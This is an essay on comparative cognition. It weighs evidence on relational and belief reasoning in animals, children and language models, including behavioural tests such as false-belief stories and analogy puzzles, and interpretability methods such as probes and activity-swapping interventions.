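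### Animals and children without tokens

Macaques are a harder case for Salay. In a study that Thompson, Rattermann and Oden describe, monkeys learned to choose a circle for identical pairs and a triangle for non-identical ones, and applied this to new pairs, but they still could not match AA with BB. Adult macaques also showed no sign of noticing relations in the looking test. They spent 52% of their looking time on the unfamiliar relation, close to chance, but 60% on unfamiliar objects. Salay could say that the monkeys never used the shapes as stand-ins for anything. But she would have to explain what the chimpanzees did with their tokens that the monkeys did not, and an obvious candidate is a difference in what each species already perceived.

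Tokens do not seem to be necessary either. Christie and Gentner (2014) wrote that chimpanzees can pass in as few as 32 trials, but only after symbolic training. Penn and colleagues, however, cite three orangutans and a gorilla that passed a version with two-item displays without that training. Thompson and Joël Fagot later tested 29 baboons with pairs of shapes on a screen. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, the experiment showed that animals can perceive analogies without language.

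Two hooded crows also matched relations without any training on that task, after Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) had taught them only to match identical items (*Crows spontaneously exhibit analogical reasoning*). Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues report the same result in parrots in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*.

These results are a problem for Salay whether or not matching relations is a second-order task. If it is, some animals can do a second-order task without symbols. If animals do it by comparing variety, as Penn and colleagues suspect, the task was never second-order, and the chimpanzees' tokens did not turn a second-order problem into a first-order one.

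Research on children supports a more modest version of her view. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden describe a game in which a child and an experimenter each had three objects arranged by size. The experimenter put a sticker under one of her objects, and the child had to look under the object of the same relative size in his own set. The experimenters arranged the sizes so that a child who looked for an identical object would choose wrongly. Three-year-olds chose correctly 54% of the time with plain objects and 32% with colourful, detailed ones. Three-year-olds who had first learned to call the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby" chose correctly 89% of the time with plain objects and 79% with detailed ones, about as often as five-year-olds. Many could then solve the problem with new objects after the experimenters stopped using the labels.

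Labels can therefore make relations much easier to use, but improvement after training with labels is not always due to the labels. Infants of 18 to 24 months improved at matching relations after three days of training with tokens for "same" and "different". Infants who had only played with the tokens and the example pairs improved just as much.

### What a token requires of its user

In 1929 the psychologist Karl Lashley argued that using symbols depends on recognising similarity, not the other way round. A chimpanzee that chooses the heart for two new objects must already respond to their being alike, or it could not tell that the heart applies. Similarly, Sally's mother can teach her to use "live in" for nests and caves, but when Sally first sees a hermit crab in its shell, she has to recognise for herself that the words fit.

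Lashley's point doesn't refute externalism, because the chimpanzee needs only to detect whether two objects are alike. That is a first-order relation, and the tokens could still be what lets the animal compare one such relation with another. But Lashley's point does mean that tokens cannot explain how the animal came to detect sameness. It is also less clear that a first-order response would be enough to apply a word when the cases the word covers look nothing alike, as with many analogies.

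### Aphasia and invented signs

One reason Penn and colleagues rejected the idea that language explains the difference between human and animal minds was the case of a man with aphasia, or language loss from brain damage. He could not produce or understand sentences, and nearly all the words he had left were nouns for things he could perceive. Varley and Siegal, who studied him, still reported in 2000 that he showed causal reasoning and a theory of mind.

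One patient is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason about causes or beliefs without sentences, despite Salay's objection that this is only one case. The case also counts against her statement that to think is to use words mentally, since this man seems to have had no words left for causes or beliefs. It is much weaker evidence about how people acquire such abilities, because he had language before his illness and may have needed it to learn them.

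Deaf children who invent their own signs are more informative about acquisition. Penn and colleagues note that some children born deaf, with no conventional language, develop gesture systems that combine signs into larger, structured units. Salay answers that these children still live among written words, other people's gestures and invitations to follow someone's gaze, so they are not cut off from human symbols. She is right that these children do not show what a child would do in isolation. But print is of little use as symbols to a child who cannot read, and if the children's gestures have a structure that the gestures around them lack, the children must have contributed it themselves.

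These children provide little further evidence for either view, because once they have invented signs, they have symbols to reason with, as externalism requires. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to know whether the children could solve problems about a relation before they had a sign for it.

### Crows and a fan

In an appendix, Salay applies externalism to the experiment on crows and weight. In *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects*, Jelbert, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained twelve wild-caught birds to drop objects into a tube for food. Six were rewarded only for heavy objects and six only for light ones. The crows then watched two unfamiliar objects hanging from strings in front of an electric fan. The heavy one weighed 10 to 15 grams and the light one less than a gram, but nothing in their appearance showed which was heavier. When the fan was on,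 only the light object blew about. The experimenter later moved both objects to a table, where the crow could choose between them.

| First touch of each new pair | Fan had been on | Fan had been off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pairs | 35 of 48 (73%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |
| Correct, each bird's first pair | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

First touches matter most because a crow could feel an object's weight as soon as it picked the object up. The birds trained on light objects did about as well as those trained on heavy ones, so a general liking for moving or still objects cannot explain the result. The crows also had not learned during training that movement predicted food. Jelbert and colleagues concluded that the birds had inferred a single property, weight, from the movement, but conceded that they might have understood only how easily an object can be moved and not, for instance, whether it would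 sink.

Henley (2020), in *Do New Caledonian Crows Represent &lt;weight&gt;?*, imagines letting the crows peck at the strings before they choose. Everyone would reject that experiment, because the birds would have felt how hard each object was to move. But wild crows, he argues, have had many chances to learn how the effort of lifting an object relates to its movement in the wind. In one training video, the draught from a crow called David blew the light object away as he took off from the table. Henley concludes that a learned, first-order relation between effort and movement is enough to explain the choices.

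Salay agrees that the crows needed no idea of weight as a cause, but she thinks they needed no representation of effort or movement either. In her account, seeing an object blow about primes a crow for little effort. If the crow has been rewarded for lifting things that take a lot of effort, the moving object repels it.

By the time the crow chose, however, both objects were lying still. Some state in the bird had to preserve the difference between them and make the bird avoid or approach an object as seeing the movement would have. By Salay's own definition, a representation causes some of the effects its object would cause if present, and this state appears to do so. She could reply that the crow had only acquired a new response to the way each object looked. Both accounts predict the same choices, so this experiment cannot distinguish between them.

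A later experiment shows that a first-order explanation needs more detail. Temeroli, Jelbert and Lambert gave eight captive kea a similar test in *Do kea parrots infer the weight of objects* (2024). The kea touched the correct object first in 24 of 48 trials when the fan had been on and 19 of 48 when it had been off. They had learned the rule about weight, because they almost always dropped the right object into the box once they could handle the objects. Like the crows, they had lived outdoors with wind and loose objects. Temeroli and colleagues suggest that kea may pay less attention to how things move because they explore by touch, though the kea also had less time to watch the fan than the crows did. Raising birds with and without experience of objects in the wind would test Henley's explanation directly.

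### Whether a classifier represents anything

Salay extends her argument to machine learning. A simple classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, succeeds when its outputs match the features it was built to track. We may call its internal activity a representation of cats, but in her view it represents nothing for the classifier. She compares the classifier to a Rube Goldberg machine, a chain of devices in which a ball rolls over a lever, the lever flips a switch, and so on. An onlooker can infer from the lever's movement that something of the right size is on it, but the machine does not use this information, because the lever only flips the switch.

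The comparison leaves out how a classifier gets its connections. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a photograph contains pointed ears, and this raises the score for "cat". Training strengthened that connection because pointed ears helped to predict the right answer. The state therefore affects the output *because* of what it indicates, which the philosopher Fred Dretske thought was what made something a representation. The state can also be wrong, since a dog with pointed ears may push the classifier towards "cat", whereas a lever that moves under a stone has made no mistake.

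Salay could reply that people chose the labels, so the answer is wrong only by their standards. That is true of most classifiers, but it doesn't show that the internal state is idle. If her argument relied only on each part triggering the next, it would also rule out a shout of "Fire!" as a representation, since the shout reaches its hearer through a chain of physical causes. Salay counts the shout as a representation because of the wider practice in which people use it. She needs to explain why training and use could not give an internal state a similar role.

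Her remark is more persuasive as a warning against inferring too much from a correct answer. A program may correctly label every photograph of a cat by responding to sofas in the background. Researchers have to look inside the program to find out whether it has a state that represents pointed ears, and change that state to find out whether the program's answers depend on it.

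## What test scores show about a neural network's simpler abilities

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and most of the evidence about whether they can reason about other minds comes from their answers to test questions. People may infer upwards from these answers, concluding that a model has a higher-order capacity because it passes a test of belief attribution or analogy. They may also infer downwards, concluding that a model that solves a hard problem has the simpler abilities a person would need to solve it. The downward inference resembles Povinelli and Henley's rule, because both go from something demanding to something it appears to require.

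### Stories about false beliefs

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) tested several models on 40 false-belief tasks like those psychologists give children. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and cannot see inside, reads the label. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". An earlier version, from January 2022, solved 70% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

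A model could get these stories right by assuming that the main character is always mistaken, a weakness of false-belief tasks that *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) also mentions. Kosinski's published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), rules out this shortcut by matching each false-belief story with three similar ones in which the character's belief is true and adding reversed versions of all four. A task counts as solved only if the model gets all eight right. A version of GPT-3 from November 2022 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. This scoring is so strict that a model that got each story right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 66% of the tasks (0.95⁸).

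In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the original stories so that Sam no longer had a good reason to expect chocolate. GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
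| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket.

A model that keeps track of what Sam knows and a model that has only learned how such stories usually go would both answer "chocolate" when the bag is opaque. Their answers should differ when the bag is transparent, so GPT-3.5's incorrect answers counted against the claim that it was keeping track. A correct answer would have been less decisive, since a model could also produce one by following a rule that connects transparent containers with true beliefs.

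Ullman thinks that failures of this kind should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 small multiplication problems correctly but completely fails on 213 × 261. A mark of 99% would hide the likelihood that it has memorised answers and has no general method. The same reasoning distinguished the table device from the long-multiplication device, but it works only if a system with the general method would seldom fail on the new problem.

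Ullman later qualified his view on this point. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) observes that a model might fail on the transparent bag because it does not connect transparency with seeing, even if it can reason about beliefs in other cases. People also did worse on the altered stories when Strachan and colleagues tested them in 2024, though not as badly as the models. The wording can mislead both people and models. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, readers may suppose that the writer had a reason for mentioning it and that Sam will rely on the label. An extra space can also change a model's answer. When the bag was transparent and the prompt ended "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", but it favoured "chocolate" when Ullman accidentally typed a second space before one of the sentences.

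Testing later models on the same stories can also mislead, because companies can train a model on published examples of its failures, and it may then answer those correctly without handling others any differently. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that anyone can download and that stay the same between tests. Trott and colleagues tested 41 such models from five families in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge, but the statistics of language did not fully explain how people responded. The trend with size makes the successes harder to dismiss as luck, but it doesn't show what kind of representation produces them.

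### An alphabet in a different order

The same dispute arose over analogies. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that language models could match or surpass average human performance on several kinds of new analogy problem. In one kind, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Holyoak had co-written *Darwin's mistake*, which argued that only humans reason in this way. The two papers are compatible, because the earlier one compared humans with other animals, whereas language models learn from human-written text.

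Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse when the problems used a reordered alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Suppose the reordered alphabet begins t, q, c, m, h, b, k, s. If "t q c" changes to "t q h", the last letter has moved two places, so "c m h" should change to "c m k". Webb and colleagues replied that this requires counting places, which language models could not do reliably without a tool such as a program that runs code. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, add that people have to keep count too, but may find it easier because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

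This reply explains how a model could understand the analogy and still fail. It does not show that the models did understand it, but researchers can test it. A model that understood the rule but miscounted would tend to give answers that are one place out, such as "c m b" or "c m s". A model that fell back on the ordinary alphabet would answer "c m j". The reply would also gain support if the errors disappeared when a tool did the counting, since the tool only counts places and does not work out how one string relates to another.

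Missing knowledge can have a similar effect on people. *ARCANA* (2026) presents analogy puzzles based on real-world subjects, such as Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and reports that people's scores depend partly on whether they are familiar with the subject. A low score on such a puzzle is therefore weaker evidence against an ability to compare relations than a low score on a puzzle that needs no outside knowledge.

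### Hard tasks passed and easy ones failed

Among people, the inference from a harder ability to a simpler one usually works. Anyone who can do research in mathematics can almost certainly count the coffee mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) notes that AI models have performed at gold-medal level in the finals of an international programming contest and contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. Yet the same models can make mistakes on questions that most people find easy.

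The test has 544 questions, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. One question shows several mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the questions in a group, they averaged 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

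Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Consistency scores are also lower than average accuracy, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The best five models solved every group when one success in four tries was enough. They seem to have been able to answer the questions, but not reliably. The test has no questions on structural analogy, although its designers had planned a category for them.

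Some visual failures are far more severe. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported results from 17 tasks, such as counting tangled loops or the regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of the 85 problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Unreliability alone would not explain scores this low, so the models either lacked an ability that people have or could not use it on these images.

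Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked about the result, it answered that the words did not rhyme. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But for the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time to edit an example as instructed. They also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrong when deciding whether something was an example of the concept. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because its scale counts guessing as 100%.

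Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a correct definition is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write the wrong kind of poem. A good exam therefore needs only a few questions, chosen so that anyone with one of the usual misunderstandings will get at least one wrong. Models may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, and the exam was not designed to detect these.

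The argument is sound, but the experiment does not measure how much people and models differ. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, but they did not give the tasks to a comparison group. Some questions were about whether a Reddit post showed a psychological bias, and people who can define the bias might also get these wrong.

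In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in reasoning about other people. They used language models to help write 1,147 two-sentence stories, and had people check them. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to answer whether Mary was likely to be aware of the mould, whether she would pay or report it, and whether it was reasonable for her to pay. An updated version of the paper reports results for 21 models, including these five.

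| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o's 15.3% on the last question is much too low for guessing. It usually called the action unreasonable, as if Mary had known what the reader knows. The ambiguity of "reasonable" may be part of the problem, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whether or not the buyer knows about the mould. That ambiguity does not affect the question about what Mary will do, which GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison, still got wrong more than a third of the time.

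### "Harder for people" and "requires"

None of these failures refutes the claim that higher-order representations require first-order ones, because none of them shows a system that has higher-order representations but lacks first-order ones. Proving a theorem about fluids does not require counting mugs in a photograph. People who can prove the theorem can nearly always count the mugs too, because they have eyes and learned to count as children, but the two abilities need not go together in a system with a different history.

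The results from *SimpleToM* fit the dependence well. Predicting Mary's behaviour from what she knows requires working out what she knows. The models usually got the question about her knowledge right but often got the prediction wrong, as we would expect if the simpler ability is necessary but not sufficient.

A few models score higher on a harder ability than on the simpler one it is said to require. Gu and colleagues say that judging Mary's action builds on predicting it, yet one small model, Ministral-8B, scored 50.0% on judgement and only 26.9% on prediction. They suggest that such models were guessing on the judgement questions. If so, the model scored higher on the harder question without being any better at it. Scores reflect guessing, wording and bias towards one answer as well as ability, so a result like this does not by itself disprove the claim that one ability requires another.

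A task requires whatever any system would need to solve it, however easy or hard people find it. Just as long multiplication requires the products of single digits, working out from the story what Sam believes requires a model to register that the label says "chocolate". For a language model, this is a first-order representation, because it can directly detect the words of the story. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends checking such comprehension separately, with stories in which the character's belief is true. If a model got those wrong but passed the false-belief stories, it would probably be using a shortcut, such as always answering that the character is mistaken. The result would be a poor reason to conclude that models can reason about Sam's belief without taking in the story.

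Success on a harder task is therefore strong evidence that a model registered the facts needed to solve it, but much weaker evidence that the model has the abilities people learn first. For example, passing a written false-belief task is good evidence that a model registered the label on a bag, but hardly any evidence that it could pick out a labelled bag in a photograph.

### Missing ability or poor performance

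A system can also fail to show an ability it has. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence* (an underlying capacity) from *performance* (how well a system does on a particular occasion). A student may know the material but fail an exam because of nerves, while another may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, to avoid assuming that a model "knows" things as people do. They complain that researchers readily question whether a model's success shows competence, but less often question whether its failure shows a lack of it.

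In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar with pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked the model which sentence was better, with 1 or 2 as the answer, and separately compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about false beliefs, where a model that cannot answer in the required format may still give a higher probability to the correct ending.

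Unequal preparation can also make a comparison unfair. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had only the test. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

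The distinction can be abused, because almost any failure could be due to an obstacle nobody has identified. The claim that a model is competent but something got in the way would then be as hard to test as the claim that a chimpanzee follows some rule or other. Anyone who makes the first claim should name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. Hu and Frank could do this, and so could Lampinen. Nobody has yet shown an equally simple change that would let the models in *An Exam for Active Observers* count tangled loops, so their scores are stronger evidence of a missing ability, at least for images presented that way.

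### Whether written steps count

One common obstacle is that a model has to answer immediately. Most language models are transformers, a kind of network that performs a fixed series of computations to produce each word or part of a word. According to Millière and Rathkopf, theorists have shown that transformers cannot solve many multi-step problems in a single pass through this series. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use each one as input to the next. Developers now train some models to write out these steps before answering.

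A model that solves a problem with notes it wrote itself has the capacity to solve it, just as Salay's child who multiplies on paper can multiply. But this success doesn't show what the network represents in a single pass, because the notes may be storing the intermediate result.

Additional computation can change a model's answer even when the model writes nothing down. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it produces a word. One test sentence described someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks". It wrote nothing in between, so the additional repetitions must have caused the change.

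When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what Mary knew, its score for predicting her behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. The reminder added no new facts, but by giving it, the experimenters showed the model that Mary's knowledge was relevant. Making that connection unaided is part of the ability they were testing. The higher score therefore shows that the model could use the information, but often failed to do so without help.

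A general instruction to think step by step had a smaller effect. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 77.2% and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 62.8%, but slightly lowered Llama 3.1 405B's. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o wrote several sensible-looking steps about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, but none of the steps took into account that the neighbour did not know about the snake.

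### Characteristic errors

Many different processes can produce a correct answer. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues therefore recommend paying less attention to whether animals and machines succeed and more to their errors, biases and other patterns in how they process information. They call this signature testing. The baboon experiment with smaller displays used this approach.

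An earlier paper, *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, shows why success rates can mislead even within one species. Researchers gave two hundred pheasant chicks three foraging problems and found no consistent individual differences across them. The paper suggests their scores depended mainly on motivation. Two tests with the same name may likewise measure different things in a language model.

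Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found in 2007 that adults who know where an object really is overestimate the probability that a character with a false belief will look there. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) point out that most tests of language models count only correct answers, and ask whether models show the same bias. If a model's bias grew and shrank under the same conditions as people's, that would be some evidence of a similar process, since there is no obvious reason why a process that never combined the character's view with the true state of affairs would produce this bias.

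However, this evidence is weaker for language models than for animals. Chimpanzees do not learn from human writing, so they are unlikely to have copied an error they share with people. But a language model may have learned from thousands of texts in which people made the error. Researchers would have to look for the pattern in new situations, where the model could not repeat what people had written.

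*CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, reports that the models' judgements are too confident and vary less than people's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to do well or badly on the same experiments, so the mismatch is probably not specific to one company's model. This counts against the claim that the models judge as people do. It does not show that they lack the abilities the experiments were designed to study, because a system could have an ability and still express its answers with too much confidence.

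### Judging by human standards

Comparative psychologists have long worried about judging animals by an unfair standard. Cameron Buckner calls one version of this mistake "anthropofabulation", comparing animals with an exaggerated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) extends his warning to models. Researchers may expect near-perfect scores before crediting a model with a human-like grasp of grammar, but excuse people's errors as slips. They can avoid this double standard by testing people on the same items, as Strachan and colleagues did with the altered false-belief stories.

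Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for denying that a model has a capacity just because it works differently from a human mind. A model that had learned an unfamiliar but fully general method of addition could still add. They think what matters is how general and flexible the method is. Hu and colleagues prefer to compare models' computations with those that people use. This is reasonable for psychologists who want to understand people, but it would be too narrow a test of whether a model can reason about beliefs.

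But a general method need not contain the higher-order representation that interests Povinelli. A model might predict very accurately what people with false beliefs will do by using a process that applies to any record that doesn't match reality, including an outdated photograph, without representing beliefs *as* beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found signs of such a process in the internal activity of two models, but left open whether the models also use something specific to beliefs.

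## What evidence from inside a neural network adds

Povinelli's argument concerns what an observer can learn from behaviour, but two chimpanzees that make the same gesture could still have different internal states. Researchers can't copy part of one chimpanzee's brain activity into another, but they can record every number a neural network computes, replace some of them and run the same input again. This lets them test whether the first-order states that *could* have produced an answer actually did.

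Internal evidence therefore avoids Povinelli's argument as he states it, since he shows only that first-order states would be enough to produce the behavior. But internal evidence can also fail to distinguish between hypotheses. An internal state that correlates with a character's belief may also correlate with a word in the story or the order of the sentences, and researchers have to find out which of these affects the network's answer.

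### Reading a variable from a network's activity

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and each layer of the network changes these lists. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from them. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To find out whether a language model represents what Bob knows about a bottle, researchers would run the language model on hundreds of stories and save the list for one word at one layer. They would then train the probe to predict from that list whether Bob knows what is inside the bottle, and test it on new stories.

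If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that the probe can extract, but the model may not use it. If Bob is the last person mentioned in every story where he knows, the probe may have learned to detect the order of the names. And because the lists preserve much of the text, a powerful probe could itself infer what Bob knows, as a human reader would.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check on this. They gave each word a random label, as if by tossing a coin, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network is unlikely to represent random labels, so the score measures how much the probe can memorise. If a probe tells nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy and also predicts the random labels with 90% accuracy, memorising could explain most of its success. If it gets only 55% of the random labels right, the network's activity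 must be contributing more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Even a probe that passes the check shows only that the information is present in the network's activity.

In the best-known early example, published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello. The network never received a picture of the board, yet probes could recover from its activity which squares each player held. When the researchers changed that activity to match a different board, the predicted moves tended to change accordingly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes did much better at labelling discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, than as black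 or white.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that when probes can read several descriptions of the board from a model, probing alone does not show which one the model uses. They also found reason to doubt that such models keep track of the whole board. When they trained one further to output every square, the boards it produced often had wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. It had recovered enough of the board to choose a move, which is all its original training rewarded.

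### Swapping activity between two stories

To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers have to change the activity they think represents it. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of its activity from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a general theory of such tests, meant to guard against "just-so" stories about how networks work. Researchers write down the procedure they think the network follows, match each of its variables to part of the network's activity, and test whether changing a variable in the procedure has the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network.

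Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied this method to three models, chiefly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers, or answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing. The researchers ran each experiment at every layer, using 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

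They hypothesized that the model labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model would use their labels to find the label "second drink", and only then retrieve the word "coffee". To test this, they wrote a second story in which Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the model's activity at the last position before the answer from its run on the second story into its run on the first.

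| Layer copied | Answer to the first story | What the activity appears to hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | Coffee | |
| Any from 34 to 52 | Beer | The label "first drink" |
| Any after 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. A model that carried the name of the drink forward from the start would have output "coffee" or "tea", so the middle row strongly favours the hypothesis about labels. Ordinary test questions could not have provided this evidence, because both kinds of model would answer all of them correctly.

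The first-order variables in these stories are who handled which container and what went into it. The researchers changed the answer to a question about belief by changing these variables, so the answer depends on them. It is less clear that anything in the model represents belief. Each container is filled once and its contents never change, so a character either has a true belief about them or has none. The model is also told that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. It could therefore answer "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" exactly as it would answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", much as Povinelli's behaviour-reader predicts what a caretaker will do without any concept of seeing.

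Stories that add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" provide a better candidate for a higher-order representation. Prakash and colleagues replaced the model's activity for the sentences about who can observe whom with activity from a story in which the character could see the other's actions. The model's answer then changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Something in that activity therefore represents that one character can observe another, which is close to the concept of seeing that Povinelli doubts chimpanzees have. The model appears to use this representation to fetch the label of the person observed, so this higher-order variable would depend on a first-order one. But because the stories had only two characters, the experiment could not establish exactly what the model fetches.

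The mechanism also has limits. None of the three models consistently solved the problems about who can observe whom when there were three characters. Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed signs of the same mechanism on another set of stories, which does include false beliefs, but the labels occupied different parts of its activity. General-purpose labels and retrieval fit with Sahin, Webb and Frankland's finding of signs of a process that isn't specific to beliefs.

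### Roles in a pattern of three words

An analogy contains the relations it compares, and an experiment on simple patterns shows how a network might implement this dependence. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third. In an ABA pattern, for instance, "cat dog cat" and "sun hat sun" are followed by "pen box", and the correct next word is "pen". In an ABB pattern the second word repeats, so the answer would be "box". The researchers chose words at random from the model's vocabulary, so it could not rely on familiar combinations, and it was right 95% of the time.

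The task also rules out the shortcut that Penn and colleagues suspect baboons of using, which is to measure only how varied each example is. ABA and ABB each contain one word twice and another once, so both have an entropy of about 0.92 bits, and an animal or machine using that shortcut could not tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues traced the model's answer to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one word's list to another's. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark the last word's role, which is to repeat either the first word or the second. Heads in the middle layers use these roles to predict the next one. Heads in the later layers then fetch the word that has the predicted role in the unfinished example.

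To separate a word's role from its identity, they compared "cat dog cat", where "cat" repeats the first word, with "dog cat cat", where it repeats the second. They arranged the unfinished examples so that "pen" was the right answer in both. But copying the activity that carried the role from one context into the other made the model more likely to answer "box". As with the beer, the intervention favoured an answer that neither context would produce by itself. This is hard to explain unless the activity carries the role.

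The first-order variables are the words and whether two of them are the same, and the higher-order variable is the role. The early heads compute the role from whether the words match, and the model fails at the task without them. When the researchers removed the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero, whereas they had to remove almost all of the least important heads to have the same effect. This is good evidence that the model's use of roles depends on its comparison of words. However, the roles are not fully abstract, because the activity that represents them also contains some information about which word is involved.

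Many language models have *induction heads*, which copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting whatever followed it. The heads that predict roles are mostly different ones, which suggests that they do more than copy. Across all the model's heads, the correlation between the two functions was only 0.13.

### Predicting orbits without force

Povinelli gives gravity as an example of an unobservable cause. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which according to Newton is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

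To find out what law the model was following, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers gave a second model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law. The transformer's excellent predictions of what it could observe were therefore no sign that it represented the cause. However, the experiment tests only how the model adapts to a new task, and the model could have contained information about force that the further training didn't use.

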